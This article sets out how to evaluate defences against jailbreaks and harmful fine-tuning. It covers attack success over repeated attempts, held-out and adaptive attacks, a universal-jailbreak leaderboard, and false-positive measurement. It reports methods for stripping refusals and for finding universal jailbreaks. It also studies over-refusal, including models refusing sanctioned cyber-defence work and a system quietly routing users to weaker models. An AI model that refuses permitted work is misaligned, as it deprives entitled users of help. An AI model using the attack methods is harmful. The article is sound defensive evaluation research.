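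In one experiment, a defence appeared to achieve nothing when measured by refusal rate, but to prevent a fair amount of harm when measured by Llama Guard's safety ratings. The attack fine-tuned six models on harmful examples to remove their refusals, and the defence froze a large block of each model's layers during that training. After 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were close to zero on all six models, with or without the freeze. But Llama Guard rated fewer responses unsafe when the layers were frozen. For OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share was 89% to 95% without the freeze and 23% to 63% with it, depending on the random seed. Across the six models, the share of responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30% with the freeze, and two thirds of these responses contained an explicit legal or ethical warning.

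In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared three defences against the same kind of attack. VaccineBooster had the best score from OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315 on a scale where lower is safer, but it refused only 20% of harmful requests. Booster-Only had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but a worse moderation score of 0.401.

The evidence about the defences themselves is weak. Akram and colleagues used ten prompts, so the gap in refusals is three responses. When they trained VaccineBooster again with the same settings, it refused 40% of the prompts. They also had no undefended model for comparison.

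Their third measure, a count of harm-related terms, failed because the terms overlap with the wording of refusals. A proper refusal can therefore score as more harmful than a harmful answer. After training on harmful examples, VaccineBooster's refusals fell from 100% to 20%, but its harm score also fell, from 24 to 20.

An attack should count as successful only if the response contains harmful content, because an attacker gains nothing from a response that neither refuses nor helps. The refusal rate on harmful requests is also worth reporting, but subtracting it from 100% would wrongly count those unhelpful responses as successful attacks.

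### One attempt or many

If the company tries each attack once, it will underestimate an attacker who can try again. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt against the candidate independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The company could truthfully report that 5% of attempts succeed or that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds on about 40% of requests. For the baseline, the same calculation gives a success rate of 40% per attempt and more than 99% over ten attempts.

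The formula overestimates the risk if some requests are much easier to break than others. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on 5% of requests and never on the rest, so the success rate after ten attempts is still 5%.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) reports results for a small model that chooses between named options. On average, a single attack text succeeded against the defended version on 5.3% of items. When the attacker could use the best of ten texts for each item, success rose to 26.2%, compared with the 42% predicted by the formula. With the best of 34 texts, it reached 57.9%, compared with a predicted 84%. The single-text rate therefore greatly understated the success of an attacker with many texts to choose from, although the increase was smaller than the formula predicted by assuming that attempts are independent.

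Repeated attempts can succeed even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests in plain wording. In their main tests, none of these requests succeeded under keyword matching or the language-model judge. When they collected 100 responses to each request, 50% of the requests succeeded according to the judge and all of them succeeded according to keyword matching.

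Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts produce at least one false alarm 21% of the time, and 100 failed attempts do so 90% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. In one of its comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the rates were corrected for the judge's precision.

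The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the scenarios were allowed one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. A criterion should state the number of attempts and how the attacker may use them, and the company should set the same limits for attacks on the baseline and the candidate.

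### Which requests to count

Some harmful requests succeed without any attack. Vicuna gave harmful responses to 24% of Nguyen and colleagues' plain requests, according to the language-model judge. Three of the eight jailbreak methods scored only 32% or 34% on that model, so much of their apparent success may not have been due to the jailbreak.

A company that wants to know what an attacker can obtain should include requests that succeed without an attack, but a researcher who wants to know what the attack adds should leave them out. Khan and P took the second approach and counted only items that the model got right from the original text.

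Leaving out requests that the model would have answered in plain wording can noticeably change the attack success rate. Suppose the hypothetical baseline would have answered 20 of its 80 successful harmful requests in plain wording. Excluding those 20 lowers its attack success rate from 40% (80 ÷ 200) to 33% (60 ÷ 180). Either figure is legitimate as long as the company uses the same requests for both models.

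When Khan and P compared two fine-tuned models, they used only the items that both got right without an attack. This keeps the comparison fair but hides any decline in the defended model's ordinary accuracy, so they reported that separately. The version trained on all the attack types available to it was 1.9 points less accurate than the control, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Held-out attack families

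A model may learn to resist the attacks in its training data but remain vulnerable to others. An evaluator can detect this by keeping some attack families out of training and using them only for testing. *Antares-Smaug* does this well.

The target, Laya, takes a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several options, such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral" for a customer review. The attacker tries to make Laya answer wrongly, for example by adding a sentence to the text. Khan and P wrote four families of attack that a defence could use and nine held-out families.

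They then fine-tuned the public version of Laya in several ways, each time on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. In the control, the extra examples were unchanged copies of existing ones. In the main defended version, they were the same copies with attacks added from all four permitted families. The two models had the same amount of training and differed only in the added attacks.

| Attacks | In training? | Success against control | Success against defended version |
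|---|---|---|---|
| Injected sentences and labels | Yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Injected sentences of new types | No | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Disguised sentences and long texts naming an option | No | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Altered descriptions and decoy options | No | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Altered characters and irrelevant padding | No | 25.4% | 20.2% |

The new sentences succeeded on 60.7% of items against the public version, and fine-tuning with the added attacks reduced that by 57 points. Nearly half of the reduction came from the rest of the fine-tuning (which included 109 examples with injections of its own), since success against the control was already down to 33.4%. A comparison with the public version alone would therefore overstate the effect of the added attacks.

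Protection carried over almost completely to new sentences but hardly at all to altered characters. Khan and P describe the last row of the table as character edits in their summary, but its figures average character edits with irrelevant padding. For altered characters alone, attack success fell by only 3 percentage points, from about 35%.

The 30-point reduction in attack success on new sentences is also less impressive than it looks. Training on just one type of injected sentence reduced it by the same amount, and training on irrelevant padding with no instructions reduced it by 16 points. Like the training attacks, the held-out attacks add a sentence that names an option. A held-out family that differs from the training attacks only in wording is therefore an easy test, so a criterion should also include attacks of a different kind.

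The success criterion should also set a separate limit for each family. The plain average of the four held-out rows falls from about 20% to 8%, which looks like broad protection even though one row barely changed.

Test attacks can influence a defence even when they never enter the training data. Khan and P wrote two filters that clean up suspicious text before Laya reads it. They based the first only on the permitted families and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any held-out results. It lowered the success rate of new sentences from 36.8% to 27.0% and that of held-out character edits from 34.9% to 23.7%. They wrote the second with the full list of families in mind, and it lowered the same rates to 15.5% and 1.5%. A developer who looks at the test attacks while choosing training data may get a similarly flattering result.

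The amount of transfer may be different for a chat assistant. Laya does not generate text, a language model generated all the test items, and each defended version comes from a single training run. Khan and P also wrote every attack themselves, and most attack families have only a few examples.

### Attackers who adapt

A held-out attack is still a fixed attack, whereas a real attacker can study the defence, see which attacks fail and try others. Defences that look strong on fixed attacks have often failed against such attackers. Khan and P recount that researchers who targeted particular defences got past ten detection methods in a 2017 study, six of nine defences in a 2018 study and thirteen in a 2020 study. All thirteen had passed adaptive tests in their original papers. Khan and P also cite three papers from 2026 in which defences against prompt injection stopped nearly all attacks in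 fixed tests but failed once the attacker adapted.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning. The repair restored refusals on four models under the standard attack, but an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it on Llama-3.1-8B.

A success criterion should therefore require an adaptive test. The testers, whether people or an automated attacker, should know how the defence works and have a stated budget of time or attempts. They should put the same effort into attacking the baseline, because otherwise the candidate may look better only because the testers tried less hard to break it. Outside testers are preferable, since thirteen sets of developers tested their own defences and missed the weakness.

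Fixed attacks remain useful because they take little effort to run and anyone can repeat them on a later model. If the candidate model fails on them, the company can skip the more laborious adaptive test and return to training.

### FAR.AI's minimal standard

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. In July 2026, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that covers cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon, including biological ones. It requires that no known or easily discovered attack built from a set of common techniques can reliably obtain usable help in these areas.

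Timm and colleagues tested leading models against this standard and published the results as a leaderboard. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, they first tried every attack on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

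The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's attacks included 385 and 231, respectively. Finding one at random cost an estimated $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. No universal jailbreaks were found on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can have no known universal jailbreaks and still have an attack success rate above zero. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in every area would not be counted. The judge also missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the measured 75% needed to count. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks. That possibility doesn't weaken the finding that Grok and Gemini were vulnerable, but it makes the zeros for the other two models less reassuring.

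The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues plan to add later. They describe these attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models, and they say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security.

The standard sets no limit on false positives. The 2.3% false-positive rate that Timm and colleagues report is how often their judge mistook a failed attack for a successful one. A model that refused every message would meet the standard and tie for first place on the leaderboard, so a developer couldn't use the standard alone as the success criterion for a fine-tuning run.

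## How should false positives be measured?

The invented company's false-positive rate of 4% depends on which 500 harmless requests it tried. Suppose that 100 of them were benign look-alikes and the other 400 came from its customer-service logs:

| Harmless requests | Baseline refused | Candidate refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 look-alikes | 6 (6%) | 16 (16%) |
| 400 ordinary requests | 4 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
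| All 500 | 10 (2%) | 20 (4%) |

All of the increase came from the look-alikes. The overall rates don't show this, and they also depend on the mix of requests. If the company had used 250 requests of each kind, the two models would have had overall rates of about 3.5% and 8.5%.

### Look-alikes, twins and real traffic

Researchers have published several collections of harmless requests that look harmful, including XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject. A high refusal rate on these requests suggests that the model reacts to words or topics rather than to what the user is asking for. This rate doesn't measure how often the model will refuse real users, because the collections concentrate on requests that models tend to refuse wrongly.

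A harmless twin is a harmless request written to match a particular attack, usually on the same topic. Twins test whether a model can separate harmful from harmless requests within a topic. Without twins, the attacks might all be about explosives and the harmless requests all about cooking, and a model could score well by refusing to discuss explosives. The result depends on how closely each twin matches its attack, since a loosely matched twin is easy to recognise as harmless.

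Only a sample of real traffic, meaning requests that users sent, can show how often users run into false positives. Most real requests look nothing like attacks, though, so the sample may contain too few harmless requests that resemble attacks to reveal a problem. Reviewers also have to decide which requests were harmless, and they can't always tell from the text.

False positive rates from different prompt sets are not comparable, even for a single model. For example, the AnchorRep version of Llama-3 refused about a third of the FalseReject prompts but two thirds of those in OR-Bench Hard. So if one developer reports 10% on FalseReject and another reports 20% on OR-Bench, readers can't tell which model refuses more.

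A criterion should therefore name at least one difficult set and one ordinary set, with a separate limit for each. Testing only on an ordinary set could miss the change in the company's candidate. If look-alikes made up 1% of customer requests, the rise from 6% to 16% would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate on ordinary traffic, or one extra refusal in 1,000 requests. A difficult set alone could miss faults unrelated to resembling an attack, such as those of the defended models that left the second of two ordinary exam questions unanswered.

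The difficult set should also be separate from the training data. A model trained on look-alikes from one collection may do better on that collection than on others, so Gupta and colleagues tested their models on a second collection.

### How FORTRESS builds and scores its pairs

Scale Labs' *Fortress* describes a benchmark, FORTRESS, that pairs each attack prompt with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. Experts wrote just over 1,010 attack prompts in three areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. If an attack prompt asks for a plan to replicate a crime, for instance, its harmless counterpart might ask for a historical account of the crime.

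The benchmark gives each model an Average Risk Score and an Over-Refusal Score. Each attack prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains information that would help someone carry out the harmful act. Three language models answer each question by majority vote. A response's harm score is the percentage of "yes" answers, and the Average Risk Score is the mean harm score over all the attacks. The Over-Refusal Score is the percentage of harmless twins that the model refuses, as judged by a fourth language model.

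These are some of the results for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Average Risk Score | Over-Refusal Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Models with low risk scores often have high over-refusal scores here, but Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both.

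Scale Labs ranks the models by risk alone and lists the over-refusal score in parentheses. In these results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 tie for first place, although Claude refused almost three times as many harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts. Under this ranking, a model that refused everything would place above both.

The Average Risk Score differs from an attack success rate. One model could score 20 by satisfying one of five questions in every response, and another by fully answering one attack in five and refusing the rest. A developer would probably worry more about the second model.

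A partial answer to an attack raises the risk score, but a partial answer to a harmless twin may not raise the over-refusal score, because the checking model tests for refusals. A defence that made a model vague on sensitive topics could therefore lower the risk score without raising the over-refusal score, even though honest users would get worse answers. A company that used FORTRESS in its criterion would need a separate check on the quality of the answers to the twins.

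Interpreting the scores also requires knowing how many harmless twin prompts each one covers. Scale Labs describes the Over-Refusal Score as a percentage of 500 harmless prompts, but then every score would be a multiple of 0.2%, and most of the published scores aren't. They fit a set of about 1,010 prompts, so they probably include the private half of the benchmark.

A developer can learn more by recording the result for each pair than by averaging the attacks and their harmless twins separately. If a model refuses both the attack and its twin, it is probably reacting to the topic. If it answers both, it may not have recognised the attack. The developer can see which of these is more common and choose training data accordingly.

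### A study of cyber defenders

Computer security is a hard case because defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 single-prompt conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The responses came from three models released in 2024. Because all the students were in a sanctioned event, the researchers counted every refusal as a false positive.

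The models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rates also varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

An average of 12.2% can hide a higher rate for some users, such as a student trying to secure a server. The requests come from real users, but from an unusual group, and a bank's customers would produce very different figures. A company that draws its set of ordinary requests from real traffic should use traffic from its own users.

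#### Did attack-related words cause the refusals?

Campbell and colleagues listed 11 words common in attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the others, so they were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a listed word appeared.

The two groups contained different prompts about different tasks, although the paper's summary describes them as semantically equivalent, so some of the gap could come from the tasks. The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained a listed word, and that these account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Most of the false positives would therefore remain even if a developer stopped the model reacting to all 11 words.

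Another of their tests supports this. They trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and measured how often each program ranked a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program that used only the listed words and any claims of authorisation was right 57% of the time, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning was right 83% of the time. The models seem to have reacted to something broader than individual words, though the test doesn't show what.

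The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they were on the defending team or had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. To test whether this explanation caused the refusals, the researchers had the refused prompts reworded without it, and the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because models often respond differently to the same prompt, and if the researchers reworded only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen. Resending the refused prompts in their original wording would have shown how much of the drop was chance. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts with both a listed word and a claim of authorisation, appears to come from only about ten prompts.

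#### How accurate were the labels?

A program identified refusals by looking for set phrases. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand. They found refusals in 35% of the responses, while the program found them in 50%, and the program's labels matched the researchers' on 80%. The program therefore wrongly flagged 35 responses as refusals and missed 5 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues' overall refusal rate may not be an upper bound, although they conclude that their refusal rates are. The program flagged half of the 200 sampled responses but only 12.2% of the full set, so flagged responses must have made up a much larger share of the sample. If the sample contained 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses drawn at random, 65% of the flagged responses and 5% of the unflagged ones were real refusals. At those rates, the full set would contain about 189 refusals among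 the 291 flagged responses and 105 among the other 2,099, for a total of 12.3%, because the program's false flags and missed refusals would almost cancel out.

The rates for individual tasks are less reliable, because the mistakes may not cancel out within each task. One of the program's patterns matched any response containing "potentially malicious", a phrase that a helpful answer about malware could easily include. The 34.3% for malware analysis may therefore be too high.

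#### Harmless to whom?

One student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds, as practice for a competition. Llama refused. The request was legitimate, but an attacker could have sent the same text, and Llama could not verify the stated purpose.

Some of these refusals happen because harmless requests and attacks can look the same, and no defence can tell them apart by reading the text more carefully. If all of these refusals count as the model's mistakes, the false-positive rate partly measures how often honest people ask for dangerous things. A company building its own test set could ask its labellers whether each request was harmless and whether a careful person who saw only what the model saw should have answered it. It would then use the requests with two "yes" answers for the criterion and report the others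 separately. Those others still matter because the users who sent them go without help, but verified accounts are more likely to solve that problem than further training.

Refusals can seriously disrupt this group's work. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, recounts that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model in July 2026, its usual cloud-based model refused the forensic work. Switching to an open model delayed the company's response. This is a single case, and Bianco writes for a security vendor and is arguing that defenders should have alternatives. Still, no false-positive rate would reflect that delay. Campbell and colleagues add that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an automated agent may fail.

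### Partial answers and weaker models

The 12.2% in the cyber-defence study combines flat refusals, refusals softened with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, and generic advice that avoids the details. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals and says that degraded answers would raise it further, which contradicts the study. A reader of that summary would think the models refused more often than the study shows.

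A criterion should list the responses that count as false positives. A partial answer counts if it leaves out something the user needed and the model could safely have given. A person or a judge model can check this by comparing the candidate's answer with the baseline's. The comparison also shows when a poor answer isn't a result of the defensive training, because the baseline's answer is poor too.

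Some systems respond to a suspicious request by passing it to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the company first planned to make answers subtly worse, without telling the user, when a prompt appeared to be aimed at developing advanced language models. Researchers objected strongly, and the day after the release Anthropic announced that it would instead openly transfer such users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

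The filters also caught requests that had nothing to do with building language models. When the article's author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system switched him to a weaker model. Fable 5 later answered the same question normally, and Anthropic said it was working to make such mistakes less frequent. One question isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate, but it shows that a filter can block a plainly harmless request. It also shows how quickly a live system's behaviour can change, so a test report should give the date, filter version and model name.

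A judge that looks for refusals would miss both kinds of downgrade, because a user who asks about protein still gets a fluent answer about protein. A tester can count the transfers that the system announces, but an unannounced transfer shows up only as a somewhat worse answer, which the tester may attribute to a lack of ability. Some of Fable's critics worried that hidden degradation would stop academics from measuring the model properly, and it would also make false positives hard to measure. The developer doesn't have this problem because it can log every time the filter acts.

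Suppose the invented company's system had quietly passed 15 of its 480 answered requests to a weaker model. Its false-positive rate would still be 4% if it counted only refusals, but 7% (35 ÷ 500) if it also counted the transfers. The higher figure may be too high, because the weaker model can probably explain what protein is just as well. The company could have people compare the two models' answers and count only the transfers that made the answer worse. Otherwise, it should count every transfer, so that it can't improve its score just by replacing refusals with transfers.

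### How many flags are right?

Even if a system has a low false-positive rate in a test, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless, because attacks are rare in real traffic. Suppose a classifier receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. If it catches 95% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 950 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the requests it flags are attacks.

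In general, if a share *π* of requests are attacks, and the classifier flags a share *t* of the attacks and a share *f* of the harmless requests, then the share of flags that are right (its precision) is

*πt* ÷ (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is small, *f* matters far more than *t*:

| Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
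| 95% | 4% | 950 | 39,960 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Catching every attack would hardly change the precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision from about 9% to nearly 50%.

In the company's test, about 90% of the requests that the candidate stopped were attacks. But attacks made up 200 of the 700 requests, so that figure is weak evidence of the candidate's precision in real traffic.

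With the same 1% false positive rate, a user who sent 50 harmless requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were independent. In practice, they are likely to be concentrated among people such as the cyber defenders, while most other users would see almost none.

#### Measuring it in use

A company can estimate its false-positive rate in live traffic without labelling every request. It takes a random sample of the flags and has people decide which are wrong. Because nearly all requests are harmless,

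false-positive rate ≈ share of requests flagged × share of flags that are wrong

In the worked example, the classifier flags 1.094% of requests and about 91.3% of those flags are wrong, which gives 1.0%.

Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. The 50 attacks that got through are among 989,060 unflagged requests, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 requests for each attack they found. This is a reason to measure attack success with deliberate attacks, and to measure false positives at least partly with real traffic.

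Amazon's 2025 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material are a real example of low precision. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and filed 1,098,047 reports. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other 1,093,671, so 0.4% of the reports were right. Amazon says that it scans training data for known material, so this was probably a matching tool and not a trained classifier, but precision is calculated the same way for both. The 99.6% that were wrong are a share of the reports, not of the harmless files scanned, so this isn't the false-positive rate. If Amazon had scanned a billion files, nearly all of them harmless, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.1%.

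#### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for the same kind of material in images. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) separates offline from online evaluation and has a section on interpreting precision in the online results. The separation makes sense because precision depends on the share of incoming images that are abusive.

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The images it flagged were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes this as an early internal evaluation.

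Comparing two classifiers at thresholds where they find the same number of abusive images is a good method, because neither can look better just by using a different threshold. But the drop in flags and the rise in precision are the same result. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of its original level, precision must rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

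The 48% reduction also covers all flags, both correct and false, so neither classifier's precision can be calculated from it. If 10% of the old classifier's flags were correct, about 19% of the new one's would be, and false flags would have fallen by 53%. If 40% were correct before, about 77% would be now, and false flags would have fallen by 80%. Both cases fit the published result, but most of the flags reviewers now see would be false in the first case and correct in the second.

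Two early testers of the classifier, fal and invideo AI, reported their own figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abusive material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures can't be ranked against each other because the first covers only the highest-scoring flags, the second counts bans instead of confirmed images, and the two companies probably receive different shares of abusive images.

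The model card also breaks down its results by racial group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. These are differences in missed detections, but false positives can be just as uneven, and an overall rate would hide the differences. The invented company could break down its false positives by task, as the cyber-defence study did, and also by language and customer type.

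How much precision a system needs depends on what happens after a flag. With its new warnings in ChatGPT, OpenAI removes a conversation that its system has flagged as an attempt to find abusive material and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. A classifier whose flags are right 9% of the time could be useful if each flag only triggered a second, more careful check. But if each flag suspended an account, about ten innocent users would lose access for every attacker.

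## What rule turns two measurements into one verdict?

Even with good measurements of both errors, the company still has to decide whether the run succeeded, and reasonable rules can disagree about the same figures. Suppose the company now wants to defend a second assistant, which refuses 8% of harmless requests before any defensive training. It trains three candidates in different ways and tries 200 attacks and 500 harmless requests on each:

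| Model | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Harmless requests stopped | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 20% | 40 | 8% |
| Candidate A | 8 | 4% | 75 | 15% |
| Candidate B | 18 | 9% | 30 | 6% |
| Candidate C | 10 | 5% | 41 | 8.2% |

All three candidates stop more attacks than the baseline. Candidate A nearly doubles the false positives, B reduces them, and C leaves them almost unchanged. For now we can assume that a much larger test would give the same rates.

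### Requiring both rates to fall

Under a joint criterion, a run succeeds only if it passes on attack success and on false positives separately. The strictest version requires both rates to be lower than the baseline's, and only B passes it. A fails because it stopped 35 more harmless requests than the baseline, and C fails because it stopped one more.

Under this rule, nobody has to decide how many refused customers a blocked attack is worth, because a candidate passes only if it has both fewer successful attacks and fewer false positives than the old model. A model that refuses everything fails, and so does the old model with a stricter blocking threshold, because neither reduces false positives.

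Requiring both rates to fall makes sense when the baseline already refuses too much. Anthropic conceded that its prototype classifiers might be impractical because they blocked so many harmless queries. Stopping more attacks with the same number of false positives would have left them just as impractical. Likewise, if customers are abandoning the company's assistant because it refuses one harmless request in twelve, C doesn't solve the problem, however well it resists attacks.

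The rule is unreasonable when the baseline's false positives are already close to zero. If the baseline had stopped one of 500 harmless requests, a candidate would have to stop none to pass, and if the baseline had stopped none, no candidate could pass. DeepSeek R1 is close to this position on FORTRESS, where it refused only 0.49% of the harmless twins but had an Average Risk Score of 74.39. A run that lowered the risk score to 10 but raised those refusals to 1% would fail, although almost any developer would be pleased with it.

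Requiring both measurements to improve is also unreasonable when the harm is extreme. If attackers want help making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a developer may sensibly refuse a few more harmless chemistry questions in exchange for a large fall in attack success. The developer should still limit false positives, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.

### Allowing a small rise

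The usual way to relax the rule is a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the criterion will tolerate. The idea comes from drug trials, where a new treatment with fewer side effects may be worth having even if it works slightly less well than the old one. Let *a*₀ and *f*₀ be the baseline's attack success and false-positive rates, *a* and *f* the candidate's, and *δ* the margin. The candidate passes if

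*a* < *a*₀ and *f* − *f*₀ ≤ *δ*

With a margin of 2 percentage points, the false-positive rate can rise to at most 10%. B and C pass, and A fails because its rate rises by 7 points.

As written, the rule's requirement on attacks is too easy to meet. A candidate with 39 successful attacks and 50 harmless requests stopped would pass, even though it blocks only one more attack and adds ten false positives. The company should also require a minimum improvement, such as cutting successful attacks by at least half. All three candidates would meet that condition.

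The same margin in percentage points can allow very different relative increases, depending on the baseline. The company's first assistant went from 2% to 4%, so it would just pass a 2-point margin while turning away twice as many honest users. For the second assistant, a 2-point rise would be an increase of a quarter. But the number of extra people refused depends on the percentage-point increase, so the company should try to justify its margin in those terms.

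Margins also add up. If the company retrains its assistant five times and compares each new version with the one before, the false-positive rate could climb from 8% to 18% even though every run passes. The company can prevent this by setting an absolute ceiling on the rate or by comparing all five versions with the original model.

### Justifying the margin from costs

A margin of 2 points is arbitrary until someone works out what 2 points would cost. Suppose the assistant receives *n* attacks and *m* harmless requests a month, and that each successful attack costs *K* and each false positive costs *k*. The run is worth having if the savings from blocked attacks exceed the cost of the extra refusals:

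*nK*(*a*₀ − *a*) > *mk*(*f* − *f*₀)

Suppose the company receives a million requests a month, 1,000 of them attacks. A false positive costs $2 on average, because some refused customers phone the help line, and a successful attack costs $500. Candidate C's 15-point fall in attack success prevents 150 successful attacks, which saves $75,000. Each extra point of false positives produces 9,990 refusals and costs about $20,000. The company could therefore accept a rise of up to 3.75 points before the run did more harm than good. A 2-point rise would cancel just over half the saving, so a 2-point margin is fairly easy to defend.

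The calculation is sensitive to the cost of an attack. These are the net monthly benefits of the three candidates compared with the baseline:

| Cost of a successful attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$60,000 | $95,000 | $71,000 |
| $5,000 | $660,000 | $590,000 | $746,000 |
| $50,000 | $7.9 million | $5.5 million | $7.5 million |

Each candidate is best in one row. B is best if a successful attack costs less than about $1,100, and A is best if it costs more than about $13,600. So if attacks are expensive enough, a 2-point margin would reject the candidate the company ought to prefer.

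The last row also shows where this arithmetic fails. At $50,000 per attack, a model that refuses everything would have a net benefit of about $8.2 million, more than any of the candidates, even though it would soon lose all its customers. A price of $2 may be realistic for an occasional refusal, but not when the assistant refuses nearly everybody. A developer facing severe harms can reasonably choose a wide margin, but it also needs a ceiling on refusals based on how many its users will tolerate.

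Some developers will have no credible figure for the cost of an attack, particularly if the worst case is a rare catastrophe. They can instead calculate the minimum cost that would justify a given trade-off. In this example, accepting a 2-point rise in false positives for a 15-point fall in successful attacks implies that preventing one successful attack is worth at least $266. Developers may still find it easy to say whether an attack would cost them more than that.

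#### Which refusals cost most

The calculation applies the test's false-positive rate to all harmless traffic, which is valid only if the 500 test requests resemble that traffic. If the test requests were all benign look-alikes, and look-alikes made up 1% of real requests, A's 7-point rise would mean about 700 more refusals a month instead of 70,000, and they would cost $1,400. The company can therefore accept a much wider margin on look-alikes than on ordinary requests. A single margin for both would be too strict for look-alikes or too lax for ordinary requests.

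An average can also hide the fact that refusals harm some users much more than others. Campbell points out that the students in the cyber-defence study were working through outages in real time, when a refusal does more harm than the inconvenience of a phone call. In conversations about suicide, a refusal may contribute to the harm that the defence should prevent. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". A company with users like these should give their requests a separate, tighter margin.

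### Comparing models at the same false-positive rate

With guard classifiers, the company can also adjust each classifier's threshold, the score at which it blocks, until all have the same false-positive rate, and then compare how often attacks succeed.

Suppose the baseline and the three candidates are all guards of this kind. A simple model shows what adjusting the threshold can and can't do. Assume that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of attacks follow one centred on *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at *t*,

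false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

attack success rate = Φ(*t* − *d*)

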